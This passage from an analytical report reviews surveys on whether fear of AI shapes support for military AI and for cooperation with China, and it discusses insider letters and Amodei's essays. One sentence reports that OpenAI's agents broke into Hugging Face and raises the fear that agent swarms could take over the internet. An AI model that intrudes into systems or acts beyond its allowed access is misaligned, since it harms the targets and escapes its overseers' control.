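| Rejects lethal autonomy on principle | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Trusts the major powers | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.11 |

The +0.10 coefficient on risks is small, but with 9,000 respondents and a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.12, it cannot plausibly be due to chance. The model predicts that a person who agrees completely with all four risk statements will score about 0.3 points higher on support for military AI than a person who is neutral on them but alike in every other respect the model covers. The same difference in expected benefits corresponds to about 1.35 points.

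The link between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use is, if anything, larger for the autonomous weapon (+0.19) than for the six uses together. This is the most surprising result, because people who fear losing control of AI have an obvious reason to reject a machine that kills with no human involved, and the wording of the question makes that reason hard to miss. Part of the explanation is that the model holds opposition on principle fixed. If fear of losing control leads someone to conclude that machines must never kill, their lower support is counted as an effect of the principle, not the fear. The estimate therefore compares people who object equally to killer robots but differ in how risky they think AI is.

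In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to give no answer. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. When they ran the model again without the 1,097 people who had rated none of the uses, the coefficient on risk was still 0.10.

### What the +0.10 leaves open

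Only one of the four risk statements is about catastrophe. The others are about jobs, election campaigns and "losing control over our lives", which a respondent could take to mean a bank's software turning down her loan. Jungherr and colleagues publish no model that uses only the catastrophe statement. Their figures for how consistently Americans answered the four statements imply that any two of the answers correlate at about 0.5 on average. People who fear extinction therefore tend to fear unemployment as well, but the correlation is weak enough that the two fears could still go with different views of military AI.

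The coefficient also describes worried people who expect as much good from AI as everyone else does, and, as the formula for controlled association showed, a link of that kind can have a different sign from the plain one. The supplement gives no plain correlation between worry and support. It does give enough to work out roughly what that correlation could be. Once everything is in standard deviations, including support itself, the coefficients are about 0.10 for risks and 0.49 for benefits. If *r* is the correlation between seeing risks and expecting benefits, and the other attitudes are left aside, the plain correlation between worry and support is about

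$$0.10 + 0.49\,r.$$

The plain correlation is zero when *r* is −0.2, which is an ordinary value for two opposed opinions of the same technology. The supplement reports that the risk scale has a variance inflation factor of 1.18, a measure of how much a predictor overlaps with the others in the model. The other predictors together therefore account for about 15% of the variation in worry, so *r* cannot be much beyond 0.39 in either direction. The plain correlation would be about −0.09 if *r* were −0.39 and about +0.29 if it were +0.39. So people who fear AI are not strongly against military AI as a group, but the published figures don't show whether they are slightly more or less supportive than other people.

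The +0.10 pools nine countries, so the American figure is uncertain too. The paper describes the link with risk as relatively consistent across countries. In a model that let the link vary by country, it averaged 0.11, and the standard deviation between countries must be under 0.07. A strongly negative link in the United States therefore seems unlikely, but one close to zero is possible.

Because the survey questioned everyone only once, cause and effect could also be reversed. People who follow military affairs may have learned from the war in Ukraine that AI is dangerous.

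### Two explanations, and a duller one

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations for the positive association. One is the security dilemma, an idea from international relations in which each state arms to protect itself, its neighbours see the arms as a threat, and everyone ends up less safe. On this account, a person who believes AI is powerful and dangerous assumes that other states will give it to their armed forces whatever her own country does. An army without AI would be exposed, so the more dangerous she thinks the technology is, the more she wants her own side to have it.

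This is the rivalry argument about China applied to militaries instead of companies, and it also assumes that the other side will go ahead regardless. The survey didn't ask what people expected other states to do, so the researchers could not check whether the link between worry about AI and support for military AI is stronger among those who expect an arms race.

Some of their other results don't fit the security dilemma well. They had expected people who doubt that international rules keep the peace to support military AI more, but those people supported it less. Worry about AI also isn't linked much more strongly to support for weapons than to support for non-lethal uses such as maps. The coefficient on risk is +0.12 for the three non-lethal uses, +0.14 for the three lethal ones and +0.19 for the autonomous weapon. But people also disagreed more about the lethal uses, and relative to the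 spread of answers, the link is about a tenth of a standard deviation each time. One result that does fit is that people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI.

The other explanation is that people agree with the risk statements partly because they think AI matters. People who follow the subject may see both large benefits and large dangers in it, and think that armies should use something so important. On this account, worried people support military AI because they take the technology seriously, not because they are frightened. The researchers suggest measuring how much attention people pay to AI. If this explanation is right, the link between worry and support should shrink once a model accounts for attention.

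The link between worry and support for military AI may partly reflect how people answer surveys, since some tend to agree with any statement and choose high numbers on any scale. All four risk statements are worded in the same direction, as are the three on the international order, and both sets of answers predicted higher support when the researchers had expected lower. Rejecting lethal autonomy on principle also went with slightly more support for the non-lethal uses, which is easier to explain as a habit of choosing high numbers than as an opinion. Ipsos removed 1,388 people who rushed through the questionnaire or gave the same answer down a whole page, and the statistical model should account for some of the remaining bias because most of its other predictors use the same format. What remains could still explain part of a coefficient as small as 0.10.

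### Distrust of China made no difference

Support for military AI seems to be a poor measure of hawkishness toward China, because people who distrust China more are not clearly more supportive. In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Jungherr and colleagues separated trust in China from trust in the other two powers and estimated its link with support in each country. The link was largest in Taiwan, where each extra point of trust was associated with 0.018 points less support, but even there the interval included zero. In the United States the estimate was −0.001. Americans rated their trust in China at only 2.90 out of 7 on average, but those who trusted it least wanted military AI about as much as those who trusted it most.

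Americans' support for military AI did rise with their trust in the United States, by 0.058 points for each extra point of trust. The researchers take this as a hint that Americans see military AI as extending their country's ability to act in the world.

Two features of the study weaken the result on China. The model controls for general hawkishness, so if distrust of Beijing raises support for military AI by making people more willing to use force, that effect would be counted as hawkishness. The six questions also mention only "the enemy", and distrust of China might have mattered more if they had named China. Even so, worried people's slightly higher support for military AI is a poor guide to their views on China. Chinese respondents, who rated their trust in their own country at 6.17 out of 7, were the most supportive of all, presumably because they were thinking of their own army.

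### When another country builds the weapons first

If the security dilemma is at work, people should support military AI more when they learn that others are arming. Experiments have tested this by giving that news to only some respondents. *AI on the Battlefield* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons and found more support among those who learned that rivals were already developing them. A 2015 American experiment found the same when other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). In that experiment, support was 61% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and worked no better.

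But in the 2025 study, news that allies were building the weapons also raised support. An ally's weapons are no threat, so self-defence can't be the whole reason. Some people may find the weapons more acceptable if friendly countries have considered them and gone ahead, or they may dislike seeing their own country fall behind anyone. Who the enemy is may also matter less than the security dilemma implies. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent had no significant effect on support.

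*AI on the Battlefield* also found, in a non-experimental analysis, that support for the weapons was highest among people who favoured AI in general, approved of militarism and American dominance, and saw other countries as competitors. The first two match the nine-country study, where expected benefits and hawkishness mattered most. The third is a worry about rivals rather than about the technology.

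Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% supported US development and 32% opposed it. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline names China, but the question, as Vigers and Lall describe it, referred only to other nations. Unlike the experiments, the survey did not use random assignment, and some respondents may have changed their answers because the wording implied that they should.

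In the Gallup survey, 87% of Americans expected foreign governments to attack the country with AI within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Because so many people expected an attack, that expectation can't do much to distinguish supporters of AI weapons from opponents. Since 48% opposed the weapons, at least 35% of adults must have both expected an attack and opposed the weapons. At least 19% must have expected an attack and said they would oppose the weapons even if other nations had built them.

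In the same survey, 41% said AI would make national security risks worse and 37% said better. Adults under 40, women and Democrats were the most pessimistic. Older people, men and Republicans were more optimistic and more likely to support AI weapons. Across these groups, worry about AI's effect on national security is therefore associated with lower support for AI weapons, whereas the nine-country study found the opposite. The two findings are compatible, because thinking that AI will make the country less safe is close to expecting little good from it, and people who expected little good were by far the least supportive in Jungherr's model. But group averages can't show what the pessimists within each group think, and the figures are over a year old. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI and their self-reported knowledge of it have since grown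 significantly.

Support for autonomous weapons also depends on how important the situation is, even when the survey question doesn't mention a rival's weapons. In surveys from 2018 and 2020, autonomous weapons were less popular than other military uses of AI, and *Adopting AI* (2023) suggests that automating a weapon raises the fear of a dangerous technology that nobody can control. Support was highest when the question described a situation of high importance to American national security, at 2.31 on the survey's scale, compared with 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general.

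### Wanting the weapons in the laboratory

Many Americans who fear autonomous weapons still want their country to develop them. The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 54% were very concerned about AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. But 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons, to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them.

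At least 25% of adults were both very concerned and in favor of the research, which means at least 46% of the very concerned favored it. Among Democrats, 63% were very concerned and 72% wanted the research; among Republicans, 49% and 79%. More than half of the very concerned in each party must therefore have wanted the country to work on these weapons. The question made agreement easy by giving two reasons for the research without saying whether the results would be used. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that fear of a military use of AI doesn't stop people from wanting their own side to master it.

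Fewer people support deploying the weapons than researching them. When Morning Consult offered a choice, 49% would research them without deploying them, 21% would develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed any research. Since only 21% chose deployment, at most about four in ten of the very concerned could have chosen it. In the same poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, a view as common among Republicans as among Democrats. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a similar result from a March Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in such decisions. Both polls took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for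 fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The dispute may have influenced some answers, though in February 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about it.

The February poll also provides a rough check on whether fear of foreign military AI explains support for AI weapons. In both parties, 55% were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States, but 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would develop and deploy AI weapons. If that fear were the main reason for wanting the weapons, support should have been about equal. People who are equally afraid of foreign AI seem to favor different policies depending on what they think force achieves. Republicans were also divided among themselves, with 48% saying the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries and 34% saying it should ban them as too dangerous and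 unethical.

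## Whether fear of AI makes people want to cooperate with China

If fear of AI makes anyone more dovish toward China, the effect should be clearest in attitudes to cooperation. If the strongest version of the common-enemy argument is right, Americans who fear AI will want rules that cover both countries, their support for those rules will rise with their fear, and they will accept some loss of American advantage to get them.

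Researchers have tested parts of the idea that fear of AI makes people want to cooperate with China by comparing people who see AI as dangerous with people who don't, and by giving people something frightening to read. The comparisons provide almost no support for the idea, and the experiments provide a little. But researchers don't seem to have run a large experiment in which they frightened people about losing control of AI and then asked them about China.

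### Seeing AI as a risk and wanting international rules

The best comparison is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, left the rules to governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The instructions described international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries".

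Before making these choices, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on either side of the midpoint and found that those who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. The choice between national and international rules depended less on how risky people thought AI was, though the researchers show this in a chart without giving a number.

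Internationalism made a clearer difference. The survey measured it by asking people whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. Those who agreed had a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost none.

Fear of AI could still matter indirectly if it made people more internationalist, but in the whole sample, people who saw AI as a risk were very slightly less internationalist (a correlation of −0.09). Distrust of technology companies may explain about half of that. People who saw AI as a risk trusted the companies less (−0.37), and people who trusted the companies less were also less internationalist (trust and internationalism had a correlation of 0.15). Holding trust constant, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and internationalism shrinks to −0.04, as calculated from these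 three figures.

These correlations pool all seven countries, which is a weakness. If the countries that worry least about AI are the most internationalist, the pooled correlation could be negative even if worried people are more internationalist within every country.

Wanting AI regulated predicts support for working with other countries better than fear of AI does, with a correlation of 0.23. But people who see AI as a risk are only slightly more likely to want it regulated (0.11), so fear does little to raise support for cooperation by making people want regulation. Some of the 0.23 may come from respondents who agree with everything, because the questions on regulation and on working with other countries were asked back to back on the same agree-or-disagree scale.

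If people reason as the common-enemy argument assumes, they should care more about having international rules for safety than for innovation, because one country's safety rules can't protect it from another country's AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that making a proposal international added about as much to its appeal when it promoted innovation as when it promoted safety. The estimated difference was −0.4 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an extra gain for safety proposals of more than about one point. A frightened minority could still reason as the argument assumes without noticeably changing the average.

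### Americans and Chinese are the exceptions

The table gives the number of percentage points that each feature added to a proposal's chance of being the one a respondent chose.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | International instead of national rules |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
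| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −4.0 |

People in five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Countries where people cared more about safety were not consistently more supportive of international rules. Americans cared a great deal about safety but hardly at all about whether rules were national or international, while Indians cared more about that choice than about safety.

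International rules were most popular for warfare, where they added 5.0 points across the seven countries, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned arms races, so people seem to want international rules more when the danger clearly crosses borders. But even on warfare, Americans showed no significant preference either way, and Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules.

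The American figure of 0.4 points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Inattention is unlikely to explain it. About 43% of Americans failed a rather demanding attention check, but the same people still showed a 17-point preference for safety, and the results were much the same when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed. An average near zero could still hide a split in which worried Americans lean toward international rules and the rest lean toward national ones. The published comparison by perceived risk combines all seven countries, so it doesn't show whether Americans are split this way.

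Lundgren and Tallberg could test this with the answers they already have. Because each person made nine choices, the test would be unusually precise. If about 700 Americans fall on each side of the midpoint on risk, the margin of error would be roughly 3 points, compared with 6 to 9 for most of the polls that could compare worried and unworried people.

Even that would not settle the question about China, because respondents may not have had China in mind when asked about "many countries", or about "other countries" in the Fox News poll. Someone who dislikes international organisations may also prefer a direct agreement between two governments, but the survey would count them as favouring national rules.

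### Giving people a reason to fear the race

The founding experiment on this subject dates from 2018, before ChatGPT, but it does cover China. For their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned people to read different texts about an AI arms race. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment, and *Appendix B* gives the exact wording.

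All participants read that leading analysts saw an arms race beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read an article in which American leaders called for much more investment to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a leaked memo that likened China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

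A third group read an article about the risk of war, which said the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they didn't fully understand or couldn't control. This could cause catastrophic accidents, such as an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. The article ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read the same paragraph about accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and his hope that, if managed well, it could serve the whole world.

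Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

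| What the group read | People | Agree: invest in military AI | Disagree: invest in military AI | Agree: cooperate with China | Disagree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war, quoting Musk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Risk of war, quoting Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

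The only significant effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment, by 27% according to the report. The 27% appears to be a relative fall in the average answer, not a fall in percentage points. The share who agreed fell by 3 points and the share who disagreed rose by 6. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the published percentages give an average of about 0.62 for the control group and 0.43 for the group that read the article, a drop of about 31%, which is close to the reported figure. The drop, if real, is equivalent to about 19 in every 100 people moving one step down the five-point scale.

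The Musk result may be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would turn up about 1.5% of the time if the article had no effect. But there were three articles and two statements, and the probability that at least one of the six comparisons would show a gap this large by chance is about 9%. The Hawking article adds to the doubt. It contained the same paragraph about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation, but its readers were no less keen on military investment than the control group. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war caused the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the paragraph's effect. If neither is true, the Musk result is probably luck.

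If fear of AI makes people more dovish, the articles should mainly have increased agreement that the country should cooperate with China. That agreement rose by only about 2 points after the Musk article and 3 after the Hawking one. The margin of error on each comparison is about 6 points, so a modest effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. The article about staying ahead of China had no significant effect either, and its readers were, if anything, slightly less supportive of both policies.

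The questionnaire probably made the articles look weaker than they were. Earlier in the survey, respondents rated five problems from a list of thirteen, one of which was an arms race between the United States and China. The description of that problem contained the same sentences about nuclear escalation and weapons neither country could control as the two risk articles. If the survey followed the order printed in the appendix, 766 of the 2,000 respondents, including some in the control group, had read this frightening passage before the experiment began, so it was unlikely to frighten them again.

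The articles also raised only one sort of fear, of a war between two governments involving weapons that nobody fully controlled. Someone afraid of that has an obvious reason to want less military spending, which may be why the articles affected only the statement about it. She might think quite differently about an AI that escapes from a company's laboratory. Experiments at the University of Zurich, which Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues published in 2025, came closer to the fear of an escaped AI by showing people headlines about existential risk from AI. A survey that showed such headlines and then asked people to rate Zhang and Dafoe's two statements would test the prediction much more directly. Three small experiments on internet forums can't settle the question, because each had about 40 people, and with about 20 in a group, a gap would have to reach about 30 points to stand out from chance.

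Zhang and Dafoe's survey could also supply the missing comparison between frightened and unfrightened Americans. Another of the thirteen problems was a critical failure of AI systems that might kill a tenth of humanity or more. Of the people shown this problem, 660 estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and 37% of everyone shown it put the chance above 60%. The individual answers are public in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, so anyone can check whether the people who thought such a failure likely were keener on cooperating with China. If the 660 split evenly between those who thought it likely and those who didn't, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 8 points. The result would describe opinion in 2018, but it would be the first direct answer to the question for Americans.

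### Cooperating and competing at once

In the same survey, people who wanted to cooperate with China were almost as likely as others to want more military AI. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05 (*Appendix C* of the report). Both statements mentioned a drawback, but many respondents evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and negotiating with it, as one would expect from the two dimensions of internationalism. A fear that makes people more willing to cooperate therefore need not make them less willing to compete.

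The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the article quoting Musk. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who warn about an arms race have to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely, since readers don't draw that conclusion themselves. They also report that 29% of the people who wanted cooperation wanted more military investment. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero. About half of the whole sample wanted more investment, so if the two answers were unrelated, about half of the people who wanted cooperation should have wanted it too.

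News that other countries are arming doesn't seem to make people give up on agreements either. *AI on the Battlefield* found that American respondents became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were developing them, but that competition from other countries had no influence on support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. This finding concerns fear of rivals rather than fear of AI, and global limits are not the same as a deal with Beijing. Still, it suggests that support for cooperation is hard to shift in either direction, since Zhang and Dafoe's articles also didn't change it.

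In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on each of several problems. The average answer was highest, at 48%, for making sure that AI systems are safe and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. So people thought cooperation was most feasible on the danger that the common-enemy argument is about, but they still put the odds slightly below even. Someone who fears AI and shares that view could reasonably support talks and also want a stronger army in case they fail.

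### What Chinese respondents think

Surveys of Chinese opinion on these questions are rare. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, as it had among Americans in Rethink Priorities' poll a year earlier. Only 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed.

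Yet 61% of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26% agreed and 14% were neutral or unsure. Fear of extinction can't be the main reason. Only 17% held that fear, so at least seven in ten of those who disagreed did not share it. They may have had other dangers in mind. When Corvino and Li asked which risks of AI concerned the students most, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy, although that doesn't readily explain why they would want an agreement between governments.

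Students could disagree with the statement without wanting cooperation. A student who expects AI to be dangerous whatever governments do would disagree, and so might one who thinks American companies are the reckless ones. Belief in cooperation also didn't mean wanting to slow down, since 43% opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems and 35% supported one.

Corvino and Li add that the answers on cooperation match the government's position and that respondents had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have chosen the answer that seemed safest. The respondents were also elites, so their answers are weak evidence of what the rest of the country thinks.

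For comparison, they cite two American polls by the AI Policy Institute from late 2023. In one, 59% of voters supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% did not. In the other, taken a few weeks earlier, 71% of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. If the two samples had the same opinions, at least 30% of Americans, or about half of those who supported the agreement, also disapproved of the chip sales.

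The 2,036 Chinese respondents to the seven-country experiment, a more recent and much broader sample, seem to contradict the students. They preferred national to international rules and had no significant preference for safety over innovation. Part of the difference is in the questions. A student can believe that safety depends on Washington and Beijing talking and still want the Chinese government to write the rules that apply in China. The respondents' strongest preference was for government authority over technology firms, and it was larger in China than in any other country. They were also the most inclined of the seven samples to see AI as an opportunity. That doesn't mean they see no danger, since Chinese respondents in the nine-country study of early 2026 leaned toward agreeing that unchecked AI could pose existential threats.

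Americans are more afraid of AI than Chinese respondents but don't clearly want international rules either, so low fear may not be why Chinese respondents don't want them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers are less willing to share authority because of their countries' competitive position, as happens with trade and the environment. If they are right, support for cooperation depends on how much people's own country stands to lose by it, and little on fear of AI. Seven countries are too few to test this, because only two are leading powers and those two differ in many other ways.

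## Worried experts, officials and company leaders

The general public's support for cooperation seems to depend little on fear of AI. People who build AI or hold office know more about it and have more influence over policy, but their views are harder to measure. The two surveys below, of researchers and local officials, asked little about China. Some worried insiders have explained their views on China at length in essays, interviews and open letters, but they chose to speak and may not represent the rest.

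### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 answered at least some of the questions. Each person saw five of thirteen problems and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" them over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

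The researchers gave most of the problems about 2.5. They gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" only 1.77, while the American public gave it 2.52 in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. Zhang and colleagues warn that the low score may be due to the wording and not to a lack of concern about the race. Researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them through careful management.

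The rating also doesn't distinguish hawks from doves. Someone who wants America to win might give the problem a 0 because he welcomes the competition, or a 3 because he thinks the risk is losing it. Researchers who took their first degree in China gave it 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those who studied in the United States and 1.59 for those who studied in Europe. The gap between the first two groups could be due to chance.

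The same researchers put preventing critical failures of AI systems among their top five problems, and 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. They rated preventing such failures slightly higher than the public did, but cared much less about managing the rivalry. The survey is too small to show much about whether the most worried researchers cared least about the rivalry. Each respondent rated five problems drawn at random from thirteen, so only about 13% of them, or 67 people, would have rated both AI failures and the rivalry. In a group that small, a correlation below about 0.24 can't be told apart from zero. The question about safety priority would be a better test, because about 200 people should have answered both it and the question about the rivalry.

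On other measures the researchers were fairly dovish. Those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at 0.73 out of 3, while the public rated its trust at 1.56. The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, compared with the public's 1.06. Among the researchers, 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took up such work. But they trusted Chinese technology companies less than every American one on the list except Facebook.

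### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

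Their worries were mostly domestic. For the years up to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. They answered "don't know" most often to questions about foreign affairs, including 24% when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers and 26% when asked how it would affect international conflicts.

The policies they considered included subsidies for making semiconductors and advanced AI hardware in the United States, which American politicians often defend as a way to compete with China. Democrats liked the subsidies more than Republicans did. In the general public, Republicans support export controls more than Democrats do, although both policies are supposed to strengthen America's position in chips. The most likely reason for the difference is that subsidies are government spending, which makes support for them a poor measure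 of hawkishness.

Hatz and colleagues also found that Democratic and Republican officials expected much the same harms and benefits from AI but disagreed about what to do. Morning Consult's poll on military AI found the same pattern among the public. In both cases, people's policy preferences seem to depend more on party than on fear. However, the officials' views are weak evidence of what people who handle relations with China think, because more than half of the officials thought it unlikely that they would make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so.

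### Slowing down together with China

The best-known statement by worried insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of the leading AI companies to the American government. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

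The letter doesn't name China or call for a slowdown now, but some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made the common-enemy argument. He wrote that the world is in a deadly race that no one will leave unilaterally, and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Commentators outside the companies have applied the argument to China directly. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* cites warnings that AI could soon pose catastrophic risks as a reason for the United States not to default to "unmitigated confrontation". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who once doubted AI's power and is now deeply worried about it, criticises Anthropic's Dario Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. It argues that hostility to China creates the danger he says he wants to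 avoid.

LawAI, a research institute, makes an argument for a truce that depends less on fear of losing control. If two powers are close to obtaining a decisive military technology, each has a good chance of coming second, so both should prefer a truce that lets them reach it at about the same time and keeps the balance of power. By that reasoning, a narrow American lead is a reason to make a deal. The law professor Peter Salib also wants a deal but expects that getting one will take pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing won't accept terms that put it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. A pollster who asked only about the threat would classify people with this view as hawks.

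### A lead that pays for caution

Amodei has argued for years that AI could be catastrophic and that democracies must build it first. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said he expects AI companies to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 10 million people with Nobel-level expertise in every field. He thought it would be a source of great national power, useful for controlling drone swarms and analysing intelligence. If he is right, building it even a short time after a rival could matter a great deal.

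His case for export controls rests on timing. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years, and that he saw no reason to give China's AI industry a "giant boost" during them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a separate statement published by Anthropic, he dismissed the fear that state AI laws would hand China the lead, and said the real danger was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". So he rejects the trade-off, presented in many polls, between regulating AI at home and competing with China.

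Anthropic has since argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese firms from copying American models, and that this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*. LawAI thinks a close race would instead give both sides a reason to stop racing. Which is right depends on whether the two governments would notice the danger in time and believe each other's promises.

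Amodei became more worried in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

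The essay combines hawkish and dovish positions on China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and that slowing down globally "will require cooperation with China". According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he set out four levels of possible coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the plan as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Shultz's hostile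 article *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

Amodei says pacing is possible without the United States losing its lead, but that depends on what China does. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and the lead Anthropic hopes for is also one to two years. If American companies slowed down alone for as long as he would like, they could use up the whole lead. He therefore needs either a Chinese slowdown or controls strong enough to hold China back in the meantime. He appears to see the difficulty. The Reuters journalist Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that he told CBS the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

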